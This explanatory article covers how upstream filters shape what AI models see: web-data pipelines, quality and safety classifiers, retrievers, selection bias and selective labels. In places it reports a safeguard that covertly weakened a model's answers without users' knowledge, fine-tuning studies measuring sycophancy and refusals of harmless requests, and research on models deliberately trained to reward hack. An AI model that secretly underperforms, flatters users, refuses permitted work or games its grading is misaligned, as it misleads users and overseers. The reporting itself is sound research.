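# Upstream filters in AI systems: how classifiers and retrievers decide what the main model sees

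## What upstream filters are and where they sit

An upstream filter is a model or rule that decides which inputs reach another model. In June 2026, the test score of one public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, depended heavily on such a filter. A separate classifier, a small model that sorts inputs into categories, had blocked many of the questions in a graduate-level science test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI calculated a score of 93.18% when a weaker model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each blocked question counted as a failure.

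The main model is the model that trains on, is tested on, or answers whatever passes the filter. The pool is everything available before filtering, such as a web crawl, a document index, or all incoming requests. The retention rate for a given kind of item is the share of those items that pass. Filters are usually much smaller than the main model because they have to process the whole pool, while the main model processes only what is left.

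Most AI products now contain several such parts. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, define a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with multiple interacting components. A chatbot that searches the web and runs code before answering is an example. They represent the system as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a model call or a search. Each possible connection from node *i* to node *j* has a function *c<sub>ij</sub>* that equals 1 or 0 depending on the user's query and the output of earlier nodes. Node *j* receives the output of node *i* only when the value is 1. In this graph, an upstream filter is whatever sets the values for connections into the main model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives this role to a system's "control logic", which determines which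 component processes an input and what context that component receives.

Filters on training data also decide what the main model sees, but they don't appear in that graph because they run before anyone uses the model.

### From web crawl to training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for nearly every step in a web page's path into the model. This makes it unusually easy to follow the path of a page such as a hobbyist's guide to repairing accordions.

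The page starts as one of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software strips out the HTML and then applies heuristics, which are simple rules about surface features. A blocklist of spam and adult addresses removes about 1% of the pool. Limits on length remove 40%, limits on symbols and non-alphabetic characters another 22%, and a rule against repetitive pages 12.5%. For language identification, a fast text classifier then estimates the probability that the page is in English, and the page is removed if that probability is below 0.65. After one more set of rules, on suspicious sentences, 38.7 billion documents remain, about 15% of the crawl.

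The language filter accounts for only 2.4% of the pool here. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) reports that in Dolma, an earlier open dataset, a language filter with a looser threshold of 0.5 removed 61.7% of web pages. Much of the gap probably comes from when the filter runs. The Olmo developers ran the language filter late because it is slow, and by then most foreign-language pages had presumably failed some other rule. They note that the order of the heuristic filters doesn't affect which documents survive. The order does affect how many removals are counted under each filter, so a per-filter count is a poor guide to what that filter would remove on its own.

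Deduplication then removes exact copies, which reduces the 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and near-copies, which reduces them to 9.8 billion. A last pass deletes long passages that recur across pages, cutting 14% of the remaining text and leaving 9.7 billion documents. Less distinct content is lost than these figures suggest, because if three sites carry the accordion guide, deduplication removes two copies and keeps the third.

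A quality classifier then scores the page by how much it resembles a reference set, a collection of examples that the developers chose as good text. In the Olmo processing run, this classifier took about a quarter of the computing time but didn't remove any pages. The developers removed pages later, when they sorted them into 24 topics and 20 quality bands per topic and decided how much of each band to use. About 3.15 billion distinct web documents, roughly one in eighty of those crawled, contributed to the final training mix.

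A safety classifier often works alongside the quality classifier. Olmo's web pipeline leaves most safety filtering to the blocklist of addresses, but *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese models, describes using a large language model to grade documents for educational value and toxicity, then training small classifiers to imitate the grades with less compute. The small classifiers imitated the grades only roughly. When each task was reduced to two categories, the best ones reached F1 scores of 0.79 for educational value and 0.70 for toxicity (F1 combines the share of a classifier's hits that are right with the share of true cases it finds; 1 is perfect). Filters at this stage therefore make many mistakes across an entire corpus.

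### From input box to answer

A user's request takes a shorter route. Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 to explain a blood test, attaches the lab report, and lets the assistant search for background information.

A retriever is a model that ranks stored documents against a query and passes only the top few to the main model, which doesn't see the rest. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) describes retrieval as one of the four foundations of compound systems, along with agents, models that handle images and sound, and the orchestration of the whole system.

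Request screening covers both the question and the passages. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated classifiers check every request for a few subjects, including offensive hacking and parts of biology. They also review everything else the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. A sentence in the laboratory's report could therefore trigger a block even if nothing the user wrote would.

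If no classifier fires, the main model answers. If one does, Anthropic's apps by default re-run the request on a less capable fallback model, show a notice and label the answer with that model's name. Programmers using the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

Screening can have more than one stage. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that on the later Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model trained to judge it. The second check takes more compute, so it runs only on the few requests that need it. Such a probe can work only once the main model has begun to read, so it sits upstream of the answer but not of the model.

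### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

These filters have much in common. Albalak and colleagues split every method of data selection into a utility function, which gives each item a score, and a selection mechanism, which turns the score into a decision. The simplest mechanism is a threshold, where the filter acts only on items that score above a chosen value. The same description fits request screening.

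In a hypothetical example to show the arithmetic, a classifier receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and blocks every request that scores above its threshold.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a harmless or useful item that the filter wrongly removes or blocks. A false negative is an item that the filter should have caught but missed. If about 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks only 5% of harmless requests will still be wrong about 85% of the requests it blocks, because harmless requests are so much more common. Any filter meant to catch something rare has this problem.

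Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed requests but block more innocent ones, and raising it would do the reverse. The right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign, because misuse could be catastrophic. Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires a better classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. The company says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content, but it doesn't report the number of misses.

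Quality and language filters score in the opposite direction, so a high score means "keep". A good page that the filter throws out is still called a false positive. Developers have also chosen very different thresholds for these filters. Albalak and colleagues list English filters with thresholds of 0.99, 0.65 and 0.5, and suggest that the newer, lower thresholds partly reflect larger models' need for more text. A lower threshold also lets through more writing in minority dialects, which language classifiers tend to score as less English.

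### What a filter does with the score

The language filter in Olmo's pipeline uses a fixed cutoff. It keeps a page that scores 0.66 and removes one that scores 0.64, and the main model never sees any page below the cutoff.

Score-weighted sampling softens the cutoff. According to Albalak and colleagues, when OpenAI's researchers filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020, they drew a random number for each document and kept the document if the number exceeded one minus its quality score. A page scoring 0.95 needed a draw above 0.05, while a page scoring 0.1 needed one above 0.9, so low-scoring pages were kept less often but not excluded. The rationale is that no reference set contains examples of everything worth reading, so some low-scoring pages should be kept. Weights can also exceed one, which means repeating a page. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the training mix drops the bottom 40%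 of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. The developers found that repeating the best pages worked better than a flat cut when good data were scarce.

Retrievers return the top *k* passages, where *k* is a fixed number. If *k* is five, the sixth-best passage is dropped even when it holds the answer, and if the index contains nothing on the subject, five useless passages go through anyway. Unlike a threshold, which applies to each item separately, a ranking depends on the other items in the index, so adding new documents can push an old one out of the top *k* even if the old one hasn't changed.

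Rerouting keeps the whole conversation but has a different, usually weaker model answer the request. The same classifier decision can lead to different actions: with Fable 5, it leads to rerouting in Anthropic's apps but, by default, to a refusal (a hard cut) through the API.

### Why filters exist

Developers add upstream filters deliberately, and a system without them would generally be worse. The most obvious reason is cost. When Albalak and colleagues described Common Crawl, it held around 250 billion pages, or about 11 petabytes, and it grows by billions of pages a month. Even after applying heuristics and deduplication, the Olmo developers had over 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) from all their sources for a training run of about 6 trillion, so they still needed a way to choose among them.

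Much of the raw web is also junk. In the Pile, an older open dataset, the most common 13-item sequences were strings of repeated characters such as dashes, one of which appeared 11 million times. Heuristics catch these strings but miss fluent, empty prose, which is why *FLUX* (2026), a paper on another web-data pipeline, says that removing weak content typically takes a trained classifier. Duplicates cause a different problem, which is that models repeat memorised passages. *Tucano 2 Cool* cites earlier work in which models trained on deduplicated text did this ten times less often.

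The benefit of quality classifiers is less widely accepted than that of deduplication. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites DCLM, a testbed for training data whose filtered dataset produced a model that scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, an earlier open model, with 40% less computing. The gap is large, but the two models were built separately and differ in more than their filters. Albalak and colleagues note that several strong datasets used no quality classifier, and they consider the benefit an open question.

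Safety is another reason to use upstream filters, and for deployed models it can determine whether the public gets access at all. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

Retrievers are limited by the main model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a context window of one million tokens. Olmo's pool of web text alone is about eight million times larger.

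### When a filter is hidden

A filter can be hidden in three ways: nobody keeps what it rejects, nobody publishes its rule, or nobody tells the person affected. In practice, a filter may be hidden in one of these ways but not the others.

Missing rejects are a problem even for an open project. The Olmo counts show how many pages each rule removed, but not whether the accordion guides were among them. A researcher would have to rerun the filters to find out. This is feasible for Olmo because the crawl is public, the rules are described in detail, and the original heuristic pass cost about $11,300 in rented computing. Outsiders can't do the same for a private pool because they don't have access to the unfiltered pages.

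Commercial developers often don't publish their filtering rules. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 has a section on training data that covers filtering in one sentence, mentioning "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Albalak and colleagues complain that knowledge of data selection has become concentrated in a few organisations, many of which don't share it. Secrecy is easier to justify for request screening, because people can evade a filter more easily when they know what it blocks.

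No step in the Olmo pipeline notifies a page's author that a classifier has put the page in the bottom band. Users of deployed models may also not be told when a filter affects them. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made its answers less effective when users asked for help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a blogger who copied out the system card's original wording, highlighted its statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic had therefore disclosed the rule, but in a paragraph that few users would read, and the people affected got a weaker answer with no sign that the rule had been applied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and changed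 the safeguard to a visible fallback.

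## How selection changes a distribution and conceals its own errors

One formula describes what all of these filters do to their pool, whether they cut, sample or rank. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the pool that consists of items of type *x*, and let *k*(*x*) be the probability that the filter keeps such an item (this *k* is unrelated to the one in top-*k*). A hard cutoff makes *k*(*x*) either 0 or 1, while score-weighted sampling gives values in between. The main model then receives items in the proportions

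*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *k*(*x*) / E[*k*]

where E[*k*] is the average of *k*(*x*) over the pool, which is the overall retention rate. Dividing by it makes the shares of the surviving items add up to 1. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, derive the same relationship from Bayes' rule for a learner that receives only some of the examples it should.

Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the pool and the filter keeps a fraction *r* of it. The group's survivors make up *s* × *r* of the original pool, and all survivors make up E[*k*], the average retention rate. The group's share after filtering is therefore *s* × *r* / E[*k*].

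How much a filter removes is a poor guide to how much it distorts the distribution. A filter that keeps a random 1% of the pool leaves every group's expected share unchanged, while one that keeps 95% can still remove any group that makes up less than 5% of the pool. The fraction kept does limit how much a group's share can grow. Because no group's retention rate can exceed 1, no share can grow by more than a factor of 1/E[*k*]. A pipeline like Olmo's keeps about one crawled page in eighty, so some kinds of page could in principle become about 80 times as common as they were in the crawl.

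### Three mild filters in a row

When filters run in series, their retention rates multiply. Suppose a hypothetical pool of 10,000 documents has 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Filter 1 keeps 80% of A, 70% of B | 7,200 | 700 | 8.9% |
| Filter 2 keeps 50% of A, 40% of B | 3,600 | 280 | 7.2% |
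| Filter 3 keeps 60% of A, 40% of B | 2,160 | 112 | 4.9% |

Overall, 24% of group A and 11.2% of group B survive, and B's share of the documents falls by about half. The three filters have retention ratios (B's rate divided by A's) of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.67. Someone who audited them one at a time might well pass all three, but the ratios multiply to 0.47. Ten filters with a ratio of 0.9 each would have an even lower combined ratio, about 0.35.

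The rates in such a calculation have to be measured on the documents that reach each filter. A second filter adds little if the first has already removed most of the pages the second would reject, as probably happened with Olmo's language filter.

Group B makes up 4.9% of the final 2,272 documents, but three neutral filters applied to a pool that was already 4.9% B would have produced the same share. Many combinations of *p* and *k* produce the same *q*, so nobody can determine *p* and *k* from the output alone.

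When two features often occur together in filtered data, the filter may have favoured the combination, or an unmeasured common cause may produce both. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, cite earlier work showing that a single observational dataset is generally not enough to tell these apart, so their method compares several. If a selection threshold changes between datasets, the observed distributions of the filtered feature and its causes shift, whereas a change in a hidden common cause shifts only the distributions of its effects. A developer who published the same crawl filtered at two thresholds could therefore help outsiders distinguish the two explanations, provided that every kind of item had some chance of passing the filter, as the method assumes.

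### Selecting on the question or on the answer

So far *x* has stood for a whole item. Training examples often have two parts, an input and an answer, and the filter's effect depends greatly on which part it responds to.

Suppose a pool contains many answers to the same medical question, and 30% of them hedge. A filter that looks only at the question and drops half of the question-answer pairs leaves 30% of the surviving answers hedged. A filter that also looks at the answer, and keeps 80% of the confident ones but 20% of the hedged ones, lowers the hedged share to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10%. If the probability *k* of keeping a pair depends only on the input *x*, it cancels out of the filtered distribution *q*(*y*|*x*), which stays equal to the original *p*(*y*|*x*), but it doesn't cancel if it also depends on the answer *y*.

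A model trained on data from the question-only filter still learns the right distribution of answers, but it has fewer examples of the filtered question and will be less accurate on it. A model too small to fit everything will also favour common inputs. More data from the same filter helps. A model trained on data from the filter that looks at answers wrongly learns that doctors rarely hedge, and more data from that filter reinforces the error.

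For a language model, the input is the text so far and the answer is the next token. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points out that the standard training objective treats each context separately, so the frequency of contexts can change without changing the ideal predictions, provided every relevant context remains in the data. Such a change is harmless. But filters on web text usually score a whole page, including the continuation of every sentence in it. A filter that removes pages containing profanity therefore also changes which word is most likely to follow an innocent half-sentence. I expect nearly all document filters to select on the answer in this way, if only slightly.

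### Two tests in fine-tuning

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested the formula on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on example conversations. They described selection as reweighting the pool, so that each example's weight in training equals its original share times a ratio equal to *k*(*x*)/E[*k*]. The average of any trait, such as answer length, then moves away from the pool's average whenever the weights correlate with that trait.

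Each run fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a subset of about 300,000 instruction-response pairs, changing only the selector and keeping the training recipe and token budget fixed. One selector chose examples that the model predicted badly (high loss), one chose examples that a judge or scoring rule rated highly, and one spread its choices across topics. A fourth used a quality or loss score, with a penalty for drifting from the pool's mix of traits. The table gives results at a budget of 10% of the pool. The enrichment columns show a trait's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool, so 1 means no change.

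| Selector | Enrichment: long answers | Enrichment: refusals | Enrichment: agreeing with the user's premise | Answer length (tokens) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 184 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Loss | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 202 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Quality | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.22 | 207 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
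| Diversity | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 189 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Trait-matched | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 190 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

The loss and quality selectors scored within a point of each other on the task benchmark (70.8 and 71.6, against 67.9 for random selection), but the resulting models' refusal rates on harmful requests differed by 8.2 points. A developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have missed this difference. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, rose most under the selector that most over-represented agreement. Answers also tended to be longer when the selector over-represented long answers more.

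Enrichment ratios predict refusals less well. The loss selector over-represented refusals by 25%, but its model refused fewer harmful requests than the random baseline and more harmless ones. Zeng and colleagues treat the ratios as tracking behaviour throughout, which overstates the match for refusals. A plausible explanation is that the ratio counts all refusals alike, whatever the request, and a model trained on many refusals of borderline requests may learn little about dangerous ones.

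The trait-matched selector is the best evidence that the mixture caused the shifts. It kept nearly all of the quality selector's task gain, scoring 71.4, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Still, the experiment used only one small model, with three random seeds per setting. The paper also combines the shifts into one index, supposedly in units of seed-to-seed noise. By that definition, the quality selector's value of 0.36 would mean its shifts were within the noise. The raw shifts seem safer to rely on, although the main results don't include their seed-to-seed spread.

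*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a case where selection explained much less. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples, usually by training it on its own answers. Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Across all methods, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) fell in 63% of runs, while sycophancy fell in only 25% and mostly rose.

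Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. If the score is unrelated to misbehaviour, selecting by it should not change how often misbehaviour occurs. They then measured the relationship and found it nearly flat. For most combinations of method and misbehaviour, the rate of bad answers varied by less than 10 percentage points from the lowest scores to the highest.

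In a test on reward hacking, methods that generated a single candidate, and so selected nothing, did about as well as those that chose among up to sixteen. The better explanation for the change in the models was the relabelling itself, which made the training set consist of answers the model had just written, in a different style and distribution from its ordinary output. A control that trained models on one unscored answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points on average.

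Sycophancy was the exception. The same control left it almost unchanged (down 0.7 points), but selecting the model's most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points. Having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8 points, but revision is another kind of rewriting, so that result is weaker evidence about selection.

The results are compatible. The selection formula predicts a shift only when the chance of being kept correlates with the trait, and three candidates from one model on one prompt give a selector far less to choose from than 300,000 examples from many sources. Africa and Mani's controls show that a change in behaviour after selection isn't proof that selection caused it. Zeng and colleagues' comparison with random selection rules out relabelling, because none of their selectors rewrote anything.

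### When reweighting can undo selection

Selection reweights a distribution, so applying the inverse weights can undo it. Cortes and colleagues show that giving each surviving example the weight E[*k*]/*k*(*x*) recovers the original distribution exactly, as long as the retention probabilities *k*(*x*) are known. In the three-filter example, each surviving document from group B would count 2.03 times and each from group A 0.95 times, which brings B back to 10%.

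Doing this requires knowing *k*(*x*). Cortes and colleagues note that when selection depends on the input alone, a developer can estimate it with unlabelled examples from the full pool, by dividing the number of survivors of a given type by the number of items of that type in the pool. A developer who has thrown the pool away can't get the second number.

Where *k*(*x*) = 0, reweighting cannot help, because no documents remain to be weighted. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies from logged data, notes that such data contain no information about regions the old policy never visited. Such a gap can occur inside a group that looks well represented. If the 112 surviving documents from group B are all in standard English because the filters removed every page in dialect, doubling their weight restores B's share but adds no dialect. GPT-3's score-weighted sampling avoided this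 problem for any page with a score above zero, whereas Olmo's language cutoff creates it for every page below the threshold.

Very small retention probabilities are nearly as bad, because the few items kept must represent everything the filter removed. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* gives an extreme case.

That 2026 paper describes a scenario in which one group had a 90% chance of selection and another had 1%. The weights reached a ratio of 681,289 to 1, and even a version of the correction given the exact structure missed by about 6 percentage points. Analysts often trim such weights to steady the estimate, but *DOLCE* warns that trimming typically changes the population the estimate describes.

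Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades over repeated passes if the network can fit all the training examples. Once it fits them all, extra emphasis on some of them changes little. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) argues that these failures all involved one family of training losses, and cites evidence that regularisation or stopping early can restore the effect. A language model trained on most of its pre-training text only once or twice probably never fits it all, so the problem is more likely to arise in fine-tuning, where developers often make several passes over a small dataset.

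### Selective labels

Reweighting corrects what a model learns from the items that passed the filter. It's harder to find out whether the filter was right to reject the others, because in many settings the outcome exists only for items that passed.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced the name, with bail as its main example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court finds out whether the defendant would turn up only if the judge releases them. Lenders likewise don't learn whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid. A closely related problem in medicine, "verification bias", arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983.

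Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) show in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the resulting evidence is lopsided. They trained an algorithm on records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. Researchers can use these records to work out what would have happened under a stricter rule, because the records include outcomes for the people it would newly jail. But there are no outcomes for the additional people a more lenient rule would release. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released, which works only if the judges weren't acting on something important that the records left out.

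They avoided some of the guessing by comparing judges. Cases in New York go to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter ones jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same variation in a method called contraction, which starts with the people the most lenient judge released and has the algorithm remove more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's.

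An upstream filter rarely offers such variation, because a single classifier applies the same threshold to every input. A random bypass would create it by letting through a small random share of the inputs the filter would otherwise reject.

The hypothetical request classifier from the previous section passed 9,415 requests, of which 10 were harmful, and blocked 585, of which 495 were harmless. The classifier will look good to an operator who checks only the passed requests, because their error rate is about 0.1%. That operator will know only that between 0 and 585 requests were wrongly blocked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar point more formally. When outcomes are known only for selected cases, analysts may have to settle for a range. The paper's single-number estimates require that selection depend only on recorded information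 and that every kind of case have some chance of passing.

A filter's mistakes can be easier to check than a judge's. If the operator has kept the blocked requests, someone can read them and decide which were harmless, but reviewing a jailed defendant's case can't show what the defendant would have done if released. This advantage is smaller for training data. A reviewer can tell that a rejected page is a good guide to repairing accordions, but not whether training on it would have improved the model.

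Errors stay hidden in the cases that people don't check. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit pipeline in which analysts review every case that the system flags but only 5% of those it clears. They can therefore see all the false positives, while most of the misses stay hidden. Anyone who tunes the system on visible errors will keep adjusting it to flag fewer cases, and the evidence will seem to support each change.

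### Retraining on what passed

The problem gets worse when developers train the next version of a filter on the items that passed the current one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a very small example to prove that even one round of this retraining can move the filter as far from the right answer as its settings allow.

Suppose every item in a pool is good, so the right filter keeps everything. The items come in two types, with *x* = −1 for 90% of them and *x* = 1 for the other 10%. The filter has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative, and it keeps an item if θ × *x* is at least zero. Training on the full pool leads to θ = 0, which keeps everything. But if θ starts slightly above zero, the filter rejects all the items with *x* = −1, and the developers see only items with *x* = 1, all of them good. Retraining on these pushes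 θ up to its maximum, because a higher value makes the filter more confident about these good items. The retrained filter has maximum confidence and passes only good items, but it still rejects 90% of the pool, all of which it should have kept.

Such a loop can start even if no filter rejects anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. The developers then collect recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may be even more skewed. Comparing the filter's input with its output wouldn't reveal the loss, because the non-native speakers are already missing from the input.

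A related loop arises when a model trains on its own filtered output. In the simplest hypothetical case, the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and the same filter runs before every round. If group B starts at 10% and the filter's retention ratio is 0.8, B's share falls to about 1.2% after ten rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* finds that a fairly small amount of real data in each round is enough to stabilise repeated training, but stabilising it doesn't necessarily restore the original distribution. If a tenth of each round's data came unfiltered from the original pool, B's share in this example would settle at about 3.6%.

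Real models don't copy themselves exactly, and this can work against the loop. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that when each cycle trained a fresh model to imitate the previous one's outputs, traits mostly did not amplify, because imitation loses something each time. Traits did amplify when the same model kept training on preferences for its own recent behaviour over its original behaviour, but not when each cycle restarted from the original model. The paper warns that a provider who keeps updating a model on user feedback could easily amplify whatever trait the feedback rewards, and such feedback is also a selective filter.

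Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy for filters that are retrained on the items they accepted. Developers include the rejected items in training by setting a plausible range for the chance that each one was good, then training against the worst case within that range. In simulated lending, this performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known. The guarantee weakens as the filter rejects more items and as the ranges widen. The method also needs the features of rejected applicants, so developers who have deleted them can't use it.

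## How quality classifiers are built and what they measure

To train a quality classifier, developers first have to decide what counts as good text. Most define it with examples, but some use a written grading scheme instead in newer designs.

Suppose a developer wants more pages like those on Wikipedia. They label 200,000 Wikipedia articles "1" as the reference set and 200,000 random pages from the crawl "0" as the negative set. Nobody has judged the random pages to be bad, and some are probably excellent. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the text and runs it on every page in the pool. The predicted probability of a "1" becomes the page's quality score. The developer then either keeps the pages that score above a threshold or samples pages at random, giving higher-scoring pages a greater chance of selection.

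Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a score measures. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both labels would give page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*))

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> and *p*<sub>crawl</sub> are how common that kind of page is in the reference set and in the crawl. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 30% of a hypothetical reference set and 10% of the crawl. Their ratio is 3 and their score is 0.75. Answers to beginners' questions make up only 10% of the reference set but 0.5% of the crawl, so their ratio is 20 and their score is about 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would keep the answers and drop every encyclopedia entry, even though the entries are three times as common in the reference set.

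### Three designs

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues built the GPT-3 filter using familiar sources of edited text as positive examples: Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in well-rated posts. The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word on the page and converts the total into a probability. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), a study of whose writing such filters favour, reports that a reconstruction of this classifier told the two sets apart with 91.7% accuracy. That figure measures how easy the sources are to distinguish, not whether the classifier can tell a good page from a bad one.

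GPT-3's developers made the random draw described earlier from a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α = 9, so a page with score *s* was kept with probability (2 − *s*)<sup>−9</sup>. That probability was 64% for a page scoring 0.95, 2.6% for a page scoring 0.5, and 0.2% for a page scoring 0. Filtering and deduplication together reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original size. Brown and colleagues don't report the classifier's share of that reduction. *The Pile* (2021) rebuilt the filter with a different classifier and reference set, and found that α = 9 kept 6.0% of its crawl data. Its developers chose α = 3, which kept 24%, because that gave them the amount of text they needed.

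*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the edited sources with questions and answers. It introduced DCLM, the testbed for training data mentioned earlier, in which models are trained on different datasets with the same recipe. Half of the 200,000 reference examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The other half paired questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with their highest-scoring answers. The negative examples were 200,000 random web pages that had already passed heuristic filters.

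The classifier was fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists over the page, and applies a linear classifier to the average. Li and colleagues also gave it pairs of adjacent words, which were its only information about word order. They kept the top 10% of documents. Together with the heuristics and deduplication, this filter reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%.

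FineWeb-Edu uses a large model's grades instead of a conventional reference set. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. Points are cumulative, so a page earns one point for containing some basic information relevant to education, and the fourth point requires clear writing and concepts that aren't too advanced for grade school. Penedo and colleagues chose the grade-school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

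Penedo and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate the grades. It consists of an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression that predicts the grade from those numbers. On pages held out from training, its F1 score was 82% for identifying those that the large model had graded 3 or higher. They rounded its output to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would leave 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

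| | GPT-3 | DataComp-LM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the standard | Wikipedia, books, pages linked on Reddit | Instructions with answers, Reddit explanations | Prompt about school-level educational value |
| Negative set | Random crawl pages | Random pages that passed heuristics | None |
| Small model | Logistic regression | fastText | Linear regression on embeddings |
| Rule | Sampling by score | Top 10% | Rounded grade of 3 or more |
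| Share kept | 1.3% by size, including deduplication | 10% of documents scored | 8.7% of tokens scored |

All three use a small model for the full pool because a large one would be too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having a large model grade just FineWeb-Edu, which keeps less than 10% of FineWeb, would cost about $46 million. The small FineWeb-Edu model scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that fastText would take 1,000 hours to score the same amount of text on a machine with 80 CPUs.

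### What filtering gains

DataComp-LM provides unusually direct evidence of a filter's effect because it allows two models to differ only in their data. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each and scored them on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and on CORE, an average over 22 tasks in which 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. Adding the fastText filter raised MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3% and CORE from 39.7 to 44.1. The size of the gain also depends on the training recipe. At a lower learning rate, the filter raised MMLU by only 3.8 points, from 25.4% to 29.2%.

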